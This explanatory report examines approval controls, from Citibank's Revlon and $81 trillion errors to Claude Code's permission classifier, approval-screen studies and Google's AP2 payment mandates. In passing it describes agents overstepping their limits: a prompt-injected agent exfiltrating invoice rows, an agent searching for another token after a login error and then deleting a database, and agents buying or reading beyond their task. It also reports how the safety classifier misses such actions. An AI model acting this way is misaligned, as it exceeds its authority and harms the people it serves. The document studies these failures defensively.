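On 11 August 2020, three people at Citibank approved what they thought was a payment of about $7.8 million in interest to the lenders of Revlon, a cosmetics company. The bank sent the interest along with nearly $900 million of its own money. The payment did not involve AI. Some of the lenders refused to return the money, and the trial that followed left an unusually detailed record of how the approval process worked.

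### A repayment that nobody intended

Citibank was the administrative agent for a $1.8 billion loan that Revlon took out in 2016, so it collected Revlon's payments and passed them on to the lenders. Revlon did not have to repay the principal until 2023. The US Second Circuit appeals court's opinion in *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022) repeats the trial judge's findings of fact almost word for word.

Five of the lenders were exchanging their share of the loan for a share in a newer one. Revlon owed those five the interest up to that day, and for convenience it decided to pay the other lenders their interest too. In Flexcube, the bank's loan-processing program, the easiest way (and perhaps the only one) was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the entire loan, which would trigger interest payments to every lender. The staff would direct the principal, about $894 million, to an internal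 "wash account" so that it stayed in the bank. They could then rebuild the loan without the five departing lenders.

The staff therefore had to enter a huge repayment and stop most of it from leaving. Most payments in Flexcube went to outside parties, so the program sent money out by wire unless staff overrode this default. Saltzer and Schroeder's design principles include fail-safe defaults, which refuse access unless someone has granted it. Flexcube's default was the opposite, so an incomplete instruction released the money.

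### Maker, checker and approver

Banks usually separate duties through a procedure called maker-checker. The maker enters a payment, and a different person, the checker, compares it with the instruction before the bank releases it. Citibank's "six-eye" procedure added a third person, the approver.

The maker and the checker worked for Wipro, an Indian outsourcing company, but dealt only with Citibank business. The approver was a Citibank senior manager in Delaware. To keep the principal inside the bank, Citibank's manual required the maker to enter the wash account in three fields:

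| Flexcube field | Manual's instruction | What the maker entered |
|---|---|---|
| PRINCIPAL | Wash account | Wash account |
| FRONT | Wash account | Nothing, leaving the default |
| FUND | Wash account | Nothing, leaving the default |

All three people believed that the PRINCIPAL field was enough. The mistake is understandable, since most people would expect a field with that name to control the principal.

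The checker reviewed the maker's entry and found what he expected. He then emailed the approver for final approval and stated as fact that the principal was going to the wash account, which the approver was supposed to verify. The approver replied that it looked good and repeated that the principal was going to the wash account.

When the checker carried out the last step, Flexcube displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank and a prompt to confirm. He expected money to go out, so he continued. The warning was accurate, but it could not help him detect the mistake, because it would also have appeared if the maker had filled in all three fields correctly. The interest was supposed to leave the bank, and the warning did not give the amount or distinguish interest from principal. It would have been much more useful if it had shown that about $902 million was leaving and that Revlon had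 supplied only enough for the interest.

The digest that UT Austin teaches developers to attach to an approval would not have caught this error either. Flexcube executed exactly the settings the approver had accepted, but he and his colleagues had misunderstood what those settings would do.

### Getting the money back

Citibank discovered the mistake the next day and asked the lenders to return the principal, but lenders who had received about $500 million refused. Revlon appeared to be deeply insolvent, and shares in the loan were trading at 20% to 30% of their face value, so without the mistaken payment they would probably have lost money. Nearly all of them had also just authorised a lawsuit against Revlon and Citibank over the loan's collateral.

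In February 2021 the trial court ruled that the lenders could keep the money, under a New York rule that sometimes lets a creditor keep a mistaken payment of a genuine debt. The Second Circuit overturned the ruling in September 2022 because the lenders had notice of the mistake and were not yet entitled to repayment. That December, all ten remaining creditors agreed to return the money, as Bloomberg (2022) reported.

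The first ruling alarmed other banks. According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb (2022), they began adding "erroneous payment" clauses to loan agreements, which require lenders to return money sent by mistake. Like Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions, such a clause provides in advance for reversing a mistake. It is a weaker protection because the bank still depends on the recipient to return the money. It also binds only the parties to the agreement, so it would not help a shop that refunded a stranger by mistake.

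### Why three approvals can be worth little more than one

Suppose each of three reviewers misses 10% of errors. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss a given error is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%. If they all miss the same errors, the chance is still 10%, and the second and third reviewers catch nothing that the first missed.

Real reviewers probably fall somewhere in between. Imagine 1,000 errors, of which 50 result from a false belief that all three reviewers share, so nobody catches them. Each reviewer also misses 50 of the other 950, independently of the others. Everyone still misses 10% of errors overall, but the expected number that get past all three is

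50 + 950 × (50/950)³ ≈ 50.1,

compared with 1 if all their mistakes were independent. A fourth reviewer with the same training would make almost no difference. A reviewer who did not share the belief, and who caught 90% of the errors it caused, would reduce the total to about 5.

These figures are invented, but they show why a bank cannot judge an approval process by each reviewer's accuracy. Every reviewer scores 90% in all three versions of the example. To judge the process, the bank would have to plant test errors and record which ones each person misses. Citibank's process was also weaker than the phrase "three-person approval" suggests, because the maker made the mistake, which left only two people to catch it.

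Maker-checker works better against fraud than against honest mistakes. A dishonest maker needs the checker's cooperation or inattention, so an honest checker adds protection even if both had the same training. To catch an honest mistake, the checker usually has to know or see something that the maker did not. Amazon's two-person review has the same limitation. A company that uses one copy of a language model to check payments proposed by another should expect many shared errors, since whatever misled the first copy may well mislead the second.

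### Independent information

More published evidence on second checks comes from hospitals than from banks, because nurses often have to verify each other's work before giving a medicine. The review *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* cites observations in which nurses carried out more than 90% of the required double-checks, but only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. Most were "primed", meaning that the first nurse's information or behaviour influenced the second nurse. Primed checks did not significantly reduce medication errors.

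The review recommends that the second nurse work from the original order, compare it with the prepared dose, and only then look at the colleague's check. At Citibank, the checker's email encouraged the approver to work in the reverse order. Had he followed the recommendation, he would have started with the bank's instructions and the Flexcube manual, written down the settings the transaction needed, and then opened the maker's entry and found two empty fields.

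Evidence for double-checking in general is mixed. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* attributes a 30% lower risk of omitted doses to double-checking. It also cites a systematic review that found insufficient evidence that checking twice leads to fewer errors than checking once. Most of the studies in that review did not establish whether the second check was independent, so they may have measured the effect of an extra signature.

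### Sight of the final effect

An approver who knows little about Flexcube can still recognise that $894 million of principal should not go to Revlon's lenders. If the program had listed the recipient and amount of each outgoing wire before releasing any of them, the staff could have compared the list with the $7.8 million they meant to pay, and their false belief about the fields would have mattered much less.

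The same applies to an agent's tool calls. A reviewer who sees only a tool's name and inputs, as in n8n, has to work out what the tool will do with them. This is easy for a simple refund but much harder for a call that starts another workflow, or for a deletion request like the one at PocketOS.

A preview can also be wrong. If its developer misunderstood the fields, it might list only the interest. The software should therefore generate the preview from the payment instructions it is about to send, not from a separate description of what the staff intended.

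### Time to check

*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* found that nurses on children's wards used primed checks to collect the two signatures their hospital required, a process it calls "performative at best". Nurses lacked the staff and time for independent checks, and some thought them unnecessary for familiar medicines. One nurse reasoned that a dose that had been right on Wednesday would still be right today.

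That nurse had a point, because repeating the same check on an unchanged prescription takes time that a riskier prescription may need. A bank could require one approval for routine payments and save its most careful reviewers for unusual ones, such as a repayment that is not supposed to leave the bank.

Haste may not have caused the Revlon error. The team received the go-ahead at 4:54 p.m., and the wires went out about an hour later. But another hour spent looking at the same settings would probably not have helped, because the reviewers misunderstood what those settings did. Extra time helps only if the reviewer uses it to consult the manual or test the result.

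### The $81 trillion credit

In April 2024 Citigroup, Citibank's parent company, credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. The Financial Times revealed the error ten months later in a report that also appeared in The Irish Times as *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280* (2025).

In mid-March, a sanctions check blocked four payments, totalling $280, to a customer's escrow account in Brazil. The bank soon cleared them, but they remained stuck in its system. Citi's technology team told a payments employee to enter them by hand on a backup screen that staff rarely used. Its amount field already contained 15 zeros, which the employee had to delete but did not. A second official assigned to check the transaction also missed the error, and the bank processed the payment at the start of the next business day.

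A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances and caught the mistaken entry 90 minutes after it posted. Citi reversed it several hours later. The approval check had failed, but the third employee was looking at the entry's effect instead of the entry itself, and so had information the other two had not used.

No money left the bank. Citi described the error as an entry between two of its own ledger accounts, which is why it could reverse the credit without anyone else's consent. It also said its controls would have stopped any funds from leaving. That may be true, but outsiders can't verify it, and the bank didn't notice until the next day that it had sent the Revlon principal.

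Citi made another mistake of this kind the same month. The Washington Times (2025) reports that an employee pasted an account number into the field for the dollar amount, creating a transfer of about $6 billion, more than 1,000 times the intended sum. The bank found the error on the next business day. According to an internal report seen by the Financial Times, Citi had 10 near misses of at least $1 billion in 2024 and 13 in 2023. Several former regulators and bank risk managers told the newspaper that near misses this large were unusual, but banks do not have to report them, so nobody can calculate how Citi compares with its competitors.

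In 2020, US regulators ordered Citi to improve its risk management and internal controls, and in 2024 they fined it $136 million for making too little progress. The bank plans to give the regulators an internal audit by early 2027, hoping they will lift the orders, according to PYMNTS's *Citi Readies Audit to Seek End of Federal Oversight and Speed Growth* (2026). In November 2026, Butcher, in *This could be good news for Citi people*, described job cuts in risk and compliance as this improvement work nears its end. She also cited a Reuters report that Citi had underestimated the risk-weighted assets of its European trading unit by $35 billion after recording some trades incorrectly.

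After the $81 trillion error, Citi promised fewer manual processes and more automated controls. A fixed limit in the software would have rejected that entry, which was more than thirty times the bank's total assets. A size limit would have been less useful in the Revlon case, because $894 million was the correct principal and only its destination was wrong. Citibank needed a rule that held the payment if the amount going out to lenders did not match the amount Revlon had sent in. Automating the data entry without such a rule could have made matters worse, because a script written by someone who believed that the PRINCIPAL field was enough would have sent out the principal every time it ran.

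## Permission prompts in Claude Code and the tests of human approval

Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent, which edits files and runs commands on the developer's computer. A developer working with a coding agent may face dozens or hundreds of approval requests in a day, most of them for harmless commands, whereas Citibank's reviewers had one unusual payment to check. Anthropic has published detailed figures on how Claude Code users answer these requests, and outside researchers have tested the software that now answers many of them for users.

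### Five ways to control the agent

Claude Code originally asked before every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains. Developers now have five choices:

| Choice | What decides whether an action runs | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Ask each time | The developer, at a prompt | Constant interruptions |
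| Allow by rule | Rules that the developer saved earlier | A broad rule covers actions nobody foresaw |
| Sandbox | Limits on the files and network the agent can reach | Some legitimate work fails |
| Skip all checks | Nothing | No protection |
| Auto mode | A second model, the classifier | Some wrong decisions |

A narrow rule might let Claude run a project's tests without asking, but many developers write broader rules, such as one that lets it run any Python program, which allows it to do almost anything. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands by June 2026, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with all checks off.

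Auto mode began as a research preview in March 2026. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the starting mode on every plan since version 2.1.283, so a developer who wants to approve each action now has to switch modes.

### What the classifier receives

The classifier checks whether the user authorised an action, which is a narrower test than whether the action would help. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the example of a user who asks Claude to "clean up old branches", meaning old parallel versions of the code. Claude finds some on the shared server and tries to delete them. The classifier should block this because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

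The check works in stages:

1. Reading files and routine editing within the project go ahead without the classifier. The developer's own rules also apply first, although auto mode suspends the very broad ones.
2. For other actions, Claude Code sends the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, including the proposed one.
3. The classifier gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt.
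4. If it says block, it considers the same material again, this time reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision.
5. After a block, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer approach.

After three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If it is running unattended, nobody is there to ask, so the program stops. That is a sensible default for a scheduled job, though someone has to notice that the job didn't finish.

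The classifier does not receive Claude's explanations, because Claude might argue persuasively for a bad action. It also does not receive the output of tools, which could contain a prompt injection. A separate check scans that output and warns Claude about suspicious text. Without tool output, the classifier often cannot determine who owns the thing Claude is trying to delete. Anthropic has since given it some more context, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work.

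One behaviour that Anthropic wants to block is an agent searching files for another token after a login error. The agent at PocketOS, which ran in a different product, did this before it deleted the database.

### What users approve

Anthropic says users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from the 93% it reported in March. The company thinks this suggests that many people approve prompts without reading them. The figure is weak evidence by itself, because a reviewer who judged every request correctly would still approve 99.9% of them if only one in a thousand were dangerous.

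When Claude instead presents plans for whole tasks, users reject 39% of them. A plan is easier to read than a command and arrives less often, so people may well give it more attention. But they can also reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring another design. A developer who approves a sensible plan still hasn't checked the commands that will carry it out.

Developers differ in how carefully they say they read permission requests. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose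 of using an agent.

Most respondents (76.6%) said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Saving attention for risky requests is reasonable if people can recognise them.

### The test with 1,053 people

Anthropic tested this by hiring 1,053 testers through a research company. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. It recorded the tester's answer and never ran the command.

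The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier, given the same commands, stopped 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the remaining figures follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If each command had needed approval from both the testers and the classifier, they would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the classifier alone. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed. As with Citibank's reviewers, the second check added little where the first had failed.

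Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. This is the most direct evidence of approval fatigue in Claude Code, although part of the fall could be because people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. Fatigue can't be the main explanation for the overall result, because testers approved more than four in five dangerous commands even early on. They may not have understood the commands, or may not have cared much about a project that wasn't theirs.

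The announcement does not list the commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was. It also omits how many harmless commands the testers and the classifier blocked, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result. It published the study in the announcement that made auto mode the default, and it advertises that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. Longer unattended runs also increase the use of its models.

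Its evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm, and developers chose their own mode. If they kept manual approval for riskier work, those sessions would contain more harm however well people reviewed them.

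### Why the classifier's error rates differ

In March, Anthropic reported that the classifier missed 17% of dangerous actions. That is about nine of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions, and statistical uncertainty alone gives a range of roughly 9% to 30%. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's staff, or about 40.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, got a far worse result. They gave Claude Code 128 routine operations tasks with deliberately ambiguous wording, such as cancelling old computing jobs or restarting faulty services. Each task had an answer key listing what the agent was allowed to change. The agent attempted 142 actions outside those limits, and auto mode allowed 115 of them (81%).

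Auto mode doesn't send every action to the classifier, and 51 of the 115 never reached it. Among the actions it checked, the classifier missed 64 of 91 unsafe ones (70%) and blocked 22 of 69 safe ones (32%).

| Test | Dangerous actions | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Staff sessions, March | 52 real cases of Claude exceeding its instructions | 17% |
| Ambiguous operations tasks, April | 142 changes outside an answer key | 81% |
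| Planted commands, August | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% |
| The same operations tasks, November | 24 changes outside the answer key | 54% |

Ji and colleagues say their figure doesn't contradict Anthropic's, because they deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets close together. An employee had refused, or someone had later flagged, each of Anthropic's 52 cases, so people had already recognised them as wrong. The commands planted in August were meant to be dangerous regardless of who had asked for them.

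Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reported the November result in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. They reran the tasks on newer versions of Claude Code and on two competitors, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. Of 143 actions outside the answer key, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the user's request nor the tools' output. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files connected with a range of tickets. The answer key allowed deletion of only the user's own files, but the request didn't mention ownership.

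Yang and colleagues then added the missing limits to the requests and reran the classifiers on the same actions. Claude Code's misses fell from 67% to 8%, and its wrongful blocks from 42% to 2%. When the agents repeated the tasks from the start with the limits stated, none of them attempted a forbidden change. Claude Code reached the correct final result in 94% of tasks, up from 25%.

Better models did not reliably help. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the classifier, Claude Code missed only one of 24 actions, but only because the model refused to answer at the second stage and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. Wrongful blocks in a separate set of 224 permitted actions rose from 23 to 134. Decisions also varied between runs. The default classifier missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions in three runs, whereas a fixed rule would have given the same answers each time.

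These experiments used complete and correct limits taken from the answer key, whereas real users will forget some. But users usually know whose files they meant, so an attentive user at a prompt might catch a deletion that the classifier could not identify as wrong. Nobody tested people on these ambiguous tasks, so the August study doesn't show that the classifier would outperform them on those tasks.

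Anthropic found a related problem in the cases its own classifier missed. The classifier had usually identified the danger but mistook something the user had said for consent. For example, it treated "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite shared history. The March post describes auto mode as "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action, and the August announcement still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production themselves. This advice makes sense if such changes are rare enough for people to read each one properly.

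### Four approval screens compared

People can also make better decisions when they see better information. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, 20 for each screen. Each volunteer judged six unsafe and six legitimate requests, for 960 decisions in total. The tasks involved email, calendars, shared documents and procurement.

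In the main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. A prompt injection in a supplier's note causes the agent to copy the individual invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know what is in the file.

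The simplest screen briefly described the action. The next added exact details, such as the file and recipient. The third also showed the user's original instruction and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The last screen connected the facts shown on the third, stating that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and was about to send it to the auditor. It linked this statement to the relevant log entries and left the reviewer to decide whether the action broke the instruction.

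| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 23.4 seconds |
| Instruction and full log | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 38.6 seconds |
| Consequence, with linked evidence | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 33.2 seconds |

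Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of arranging it around the consequence is less certain. After adjustment for differences between tasks and participants, the last screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, participants approved 7 of 30 requests with each screen.

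The better screens also led people to refuse more legitimate work, which matters when most requests are legitimate. Suppose a department handles 1,000 requests, of which 10 are unsafe. At the rates in the experiment, replacing the plainest screen with the best one would prevent about three more unsafe actions and wrongly stop about 58 more legitimate ones. Reviewing would also take nearly five more hours if each decision took the median time. That could be worthwhile for large payments but not for corrections to phone numbers.

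The participants were volunteers recruited through social media, and half of the requests they judged were unsafe. In a real queue where almost every request is safe, people would probably pay less attention.

The last screen depends on software that tracks where each file came from. In a separate test, that software recognised 107 of 120 violations. For many of the 13 it missed, a reviewer would have received no useful statement of the consequences. The reviewer might also trust the screen more because it is usually right.

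*Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a different way to find out what a command would do, by running it in an isolated environment first and reporting what it changed. In one case, a user asked for a routine database update, but the program that performed it also deleted three tables. The report showed that the database had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes, which was enough to justify blocking the command. A model made the decisions in this design, but a person could use the same report, which is the kind of preview that Citibank's staff lacked.

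### Rules written in advance

Another way to reduce the number of prompts is to have people decide in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. The assistant attempted 18 actions, including seven that went beyond its task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

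One group approved or denied every action. A second group approved or denied only the actions that a model referred to them. The third group first wrote a rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

The group with rules did worst. It blocked about 40% of the excessive actions, compared with 60% in the group that judged everything and 54% in the group with the model. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. They had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group.

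It isn't clear why these people were more permissive. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel they had already dealt with the risk. Yan also recruited extra participants for this group after the initial random assignment, so the groups may have differed from the start. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9 but did not reliably reduce the total time, including setup.

In the group with the model, the model referred all seven excessive actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. Referring excessive actions to a person is only useful if that person has a reason to refuse them. The prompts described each action but did not explain that it fell outside the task.

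"Ask" may have been popular because the categories were so broad. Few people want an assistant that can never spend money, or one that can spend it on anything. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes ConLeash, a system that offers narrower choices. When an agent tries to email a report, the usual prompt offers "Allow Once" or "Always Allow", and "Always Allow" covers any future attachment and recipient. ConLeash offers permissions limited to particular folders and recipients, and prompts the user again if the agent goes outside them.

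In a study with 16 participants, people granted these limited standing permissions 3.5 times as often as they granted unlimited ones with the usual prompt. Fifteen preferred ConLeash, and one had no preference. The sample is small, and a preference doesn't prove that people chose safe limits. But the results suggest that some people click "Always Allow" because the prompt doesn't offer the permission they want.

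### File damage and the case for undo

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents damaging or leaking files, or of weaknesses that could let them do so. Absent or poorly informed user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt had not given enough information. Some involved both. In one case, the agent asked to run a setup script with an ordinary name, and the prompt didn't indicate what the script contained.

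Among the reports of actual or demonstrated harm where the outcome was known, 40% involved damage that nobody could fully repair. People are more likely to report serious losses than trivial ones, so this isn't the rate for all mistakes. But the figure weakens the assumption that a developer can always restore an earlier version. Some of the lost files were personal documents without backups, and others were recent work not yet saved to version control.

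Zhong and colleagues propose making file changes reversible and asking permission for them less often. Their system, YoloFS, holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. The agent can inspect and undo the effects of each command, and the user reviews the combined result at the end. YoloFS still asks before the agent reads sensitive files, because disclosing a password cannot be undone.

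Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of the 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In the other three, the changes remained in the holding area, where the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as usual with fewer interruptions. The final review could still fail if the user accepts a long list of changes without reading it, but the user has to check changes only once instead of repeatedly.

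### From developers to finance and operations staff

The 13.6% figure should not be applied directly to people who approve refunds or supplier payments. An accounts clerk can understand a payee and an amount more easily than a developer can interpret an unfamiliar command. The clerk may also have an invoice to check the request against, and is answerable for a real loss. Developers usually approve their own agent's actions and want the task finished, whereas a finance approver should be a different person from the requester.

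People rejected a larger share of unsafe requests in the studies closest to office work than in Anthropic's study. They rejected 45% of unsafe requests on Hossain and colleagues' plainest screen, and 60% of excessive actions when Yan asked them about every action. However, unsafe requests made up half of the first study and more than a third of the second. Anthropic planted only one in each session, which is closer to a real payment queue, where staff may go for weeks without seeing a bad request. The higher frequency of unsafe requests, rather than clearer descriptions or more careful people, probably explains part of the gap between the results.

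Finance and operations staff also have less context than developers. A developer typed the request and can remember its purpose, but a supervisor who receives a refund request in Slack may know nothing about the conversation that led to it. The approval screen therefore needs to show the original instruction and the relevant evidence, such as the customer's complaint and the warehouse receipt. Operations staff approving a server change are in a similar position, and often have to read commands as well.

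The decline over a session probably carries over to repetitive office work, though no study here measured it in a finance department. It is more likely to affect someone clearing 200 invoices on the last afternoon of the month, who is in a similar position to a developer on the fiftieth prompt, than someone who approves four payments a day. A company that plants test errors among its requests could measure the decline by comparing the share caught at the start and end of the queue.

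Auto mode would need more adaptation because its default rules concern code, servers and credentials. They do not cover limits such as a shop's policy of refunding a dishwasher only after the warehouse has received it. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that a company should write such limits down before using any model to approve business actions. Ordinary software can then enforce many of them without a model.

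Undo carries over only partly from software development to business systems. A company can hold an agent's edits to customer records in a draft and let someone review them together, much as YoloFS does with files. It can also hold outgoing payments until the end of the day, so the reviewer can compare the total with the expected amount. After the money has left, though, finance staff have no equivalent of the saved versions a developer can restore.

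The threshold for approval also affects how well people review. The shop in the earlier example asks a supervisor to approve every refund above $200. If it lowered the limit to $20 after a mistake, the supervisor would see more of the bad refunds but also many more good ones. The supervisor might then review the $480 refund less carefully.

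## Signed payment limits in the Agent Payments Protocol

A shop can enforce a refund limit in its own software. A purchase by an agent involves several companies, and the merchant and card network normally have no record of the limits the buyer gave the agent. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, puts those limits into signed records called mandates, which the other companies check before any money moves.

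AP2 is designed on the assumption that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every language model in the process as a potential attacker. An agent may choose a product and propose a payment, but ordinary code has to check both.

### Five roles and two mandates

The specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, divides a purchase among five roles:

| Role | Job | Can a language model do it? |
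|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent | Finds the product, fills the cart and makes the purchase | Yes |
| Trusted surface | Shows the user what they are authorising and obtains consent | No |
| Merchant | Sets the price and completes the order | Yes, except for the checks |
| Credential provider | Supplies the means of payment, such as a token for a card | Yes, except for the checks |
| Merchant payment processor | Takes the payment for the merchant | Yes, except for the checks |

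One company can hold several of these roles. For example, the company that provides the shopping agent might also provide the trusted surface, as an ordinary confirmation screen in the same app. This makes AP2 easier to adopt, but the checks become less independent as one company takes on more roles.

A mandate carries a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a private key can produce and that anyone with the matching public key can check. If somebody edits the mandate afterwards, the signature no longer matches. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the payment mandate covers how it may pay. Each has an open form, which sets limits, and a closed form, which authorises one specific purchase:

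| | Open form | Closed form |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout mandate | Acceptable products, quantities and merchants | The merchant's final cart |
| Payment mandate | Limits on the amount, recipient, card and date | The exact amount, recipient and card |

The merchant receives the checkout mandate, while the payment companies receive the payment mandate and don't need to know what is in the cart.

### Buying shoes with the user present

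AP2's documentation uses the example of a pair of limited-edition shoes that costs $199. If the user is there to approve the purchase, it follows the steps in AP2's *Flow Examples*:

1. The shopping agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs the final checkout, which lists the shoes, the price and the terms.
2. The agent asks the credential provider for the user's payment options and selects a card.
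3. The agent drafts the two closed mandates and passes them to the trusted surface.
4. The trusted surface displays them, confirms the user's identity (with a fingerprint, for example) and signs them once the user consents.
5. The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and issues a payment token.
6. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the merchant, which compares the mandate with the current cart.
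7. The merchant's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this cart and takes the payment.
8. The merchant and the processor return signed receipts.

The connection between the payment and the cart is a hash, the same kind of code as the digest in UT Austin's approval records. If C is the merchant's signed checkout and H is the hash function, both closed mandates contain the same value:

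h = H(C).

If the merchant raises the price to $249 after the user has approved $199, the merchant has to sign a new checkout, C′. Its hash will not match the one in the mandates, so the purchase stops. The same comparison stops a thief from attaching a stolen payment mandate to a different cart.

The hash also lets the payment companies confirm the match without seeing the goods. AP2 requires merchants to use a type of signature that includes a random element, so that a company cannot identify the goods by hashing likely carts until one matches.

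When the user is present, AP2 adds fairly little to an ordinary online purchase. According to the specification, a traditional checkout directly on the merchant's site can often replace the AP2 process.

### Buying shoes after the user leaves

The same user might instead tell the agent to buy the shoes as soon as they go on sale, for no more than $200. The agent drafts two open mandates. One permits buying a single pair of those shoes from that merchant, and the other permits paying the merchant up to $200. The trusted surface displays both, obtains the user's consent and signs them.

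The open mandates also contain the agent's public key, so that no other agent can use them, and an expiry time. In the documentation's example they last an hour. The user can then close the app.

When the shoes go on sale at $199, the agent fills a cart and the merchant signs the checkout as before. This time the agent signs the closed mandates with its own key and sends each one with the open mandate that permits it. The companies have more to check than they did with the user present:

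| Who checks | Signatures | Limits | Links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merchant | User's on the open checkout mandate, agent's on the closed one | Product, quantity and merchant | The closed mandate matches the current cart |
| Credential provider, and the card network if involved | User's on the open payment mandate, agent's on the closed one | Amount, recipient, card, date and any repeat or budget limits | The closed mandate belongs to the open one |
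| Payment processor | Those on the payment mandates in the token | The token covers this purchase | The payment and the cart have the same hash |

If the price were $201, the credential provider would refuse to release a payment token. If the agent put a different pair of shoes in the cart, the merchant would have to refuse the order. A dishonest merchant might skip that check to make the sale, but the signed mandates would then show that it had sold something the user did not authorise.

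A company that receives a limit it doesn't recognise must treat the limit as violated. It can then return an error that brings the user back to approve the final cart. Citibank's loan software lacked this kind of fail-safe default.

In AP2, the "user's signature" may come from either the user's own key or the agent provider's. In the second case, which the documentation's sample mandates use, the provider signs after obtaining the user's consent on its own trusted surface. This is simpler because the user doesn't need a special credential, but the merchant has to trust the provider's claim that the user agreed, and the provider has to keep its signing key away from the agent.

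### Limits on several payments

The $200 limit applies to a single payment. For repeated purchases, an open payment mandate can also set a total budget, a minimum interval between payments and a maximum number of payments. If the agent has already spent S under a budget of B, a new payment of a is allowed only if

S + a ≤ B.

Suppose an office manager lets an agent order printer supplies, with limits of $400 per order and $1,000 in total. After orders of $380 and $390, the agent has spent $770, so a $300 order would bring the total to $1,070. The credential provider should refuse that order, even though it is under the $400 limit for a single order.

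Applying the budget requires a running total of payments. AP2 specifies how to calculate it, but the total is correct only if the company keeping it sees every payment. If an agent could use the same mandate through two credential providers that didn't share records, each might allow $1,000.

The documentation is also inconsistent about units. It gives the limit for a single payment in cents, so $200 is written as 20000, but its example budget appears to be in dollars. A developer who entered a $1,000 budget in cents could authorise $100,000.

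### The replay problems in version 0.1

The original AP2 had three kinds of mandate: an intent mandate for purchases made while the user was absent, a cart mandate for purchases made with the user present, and a payment mandate that showed the card network that an agent was involved. Version 0.1 concentrated on purchases with the user present. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found ways to reuse AP2 mandates (a replay attack) or attach them to another transaction without detection.

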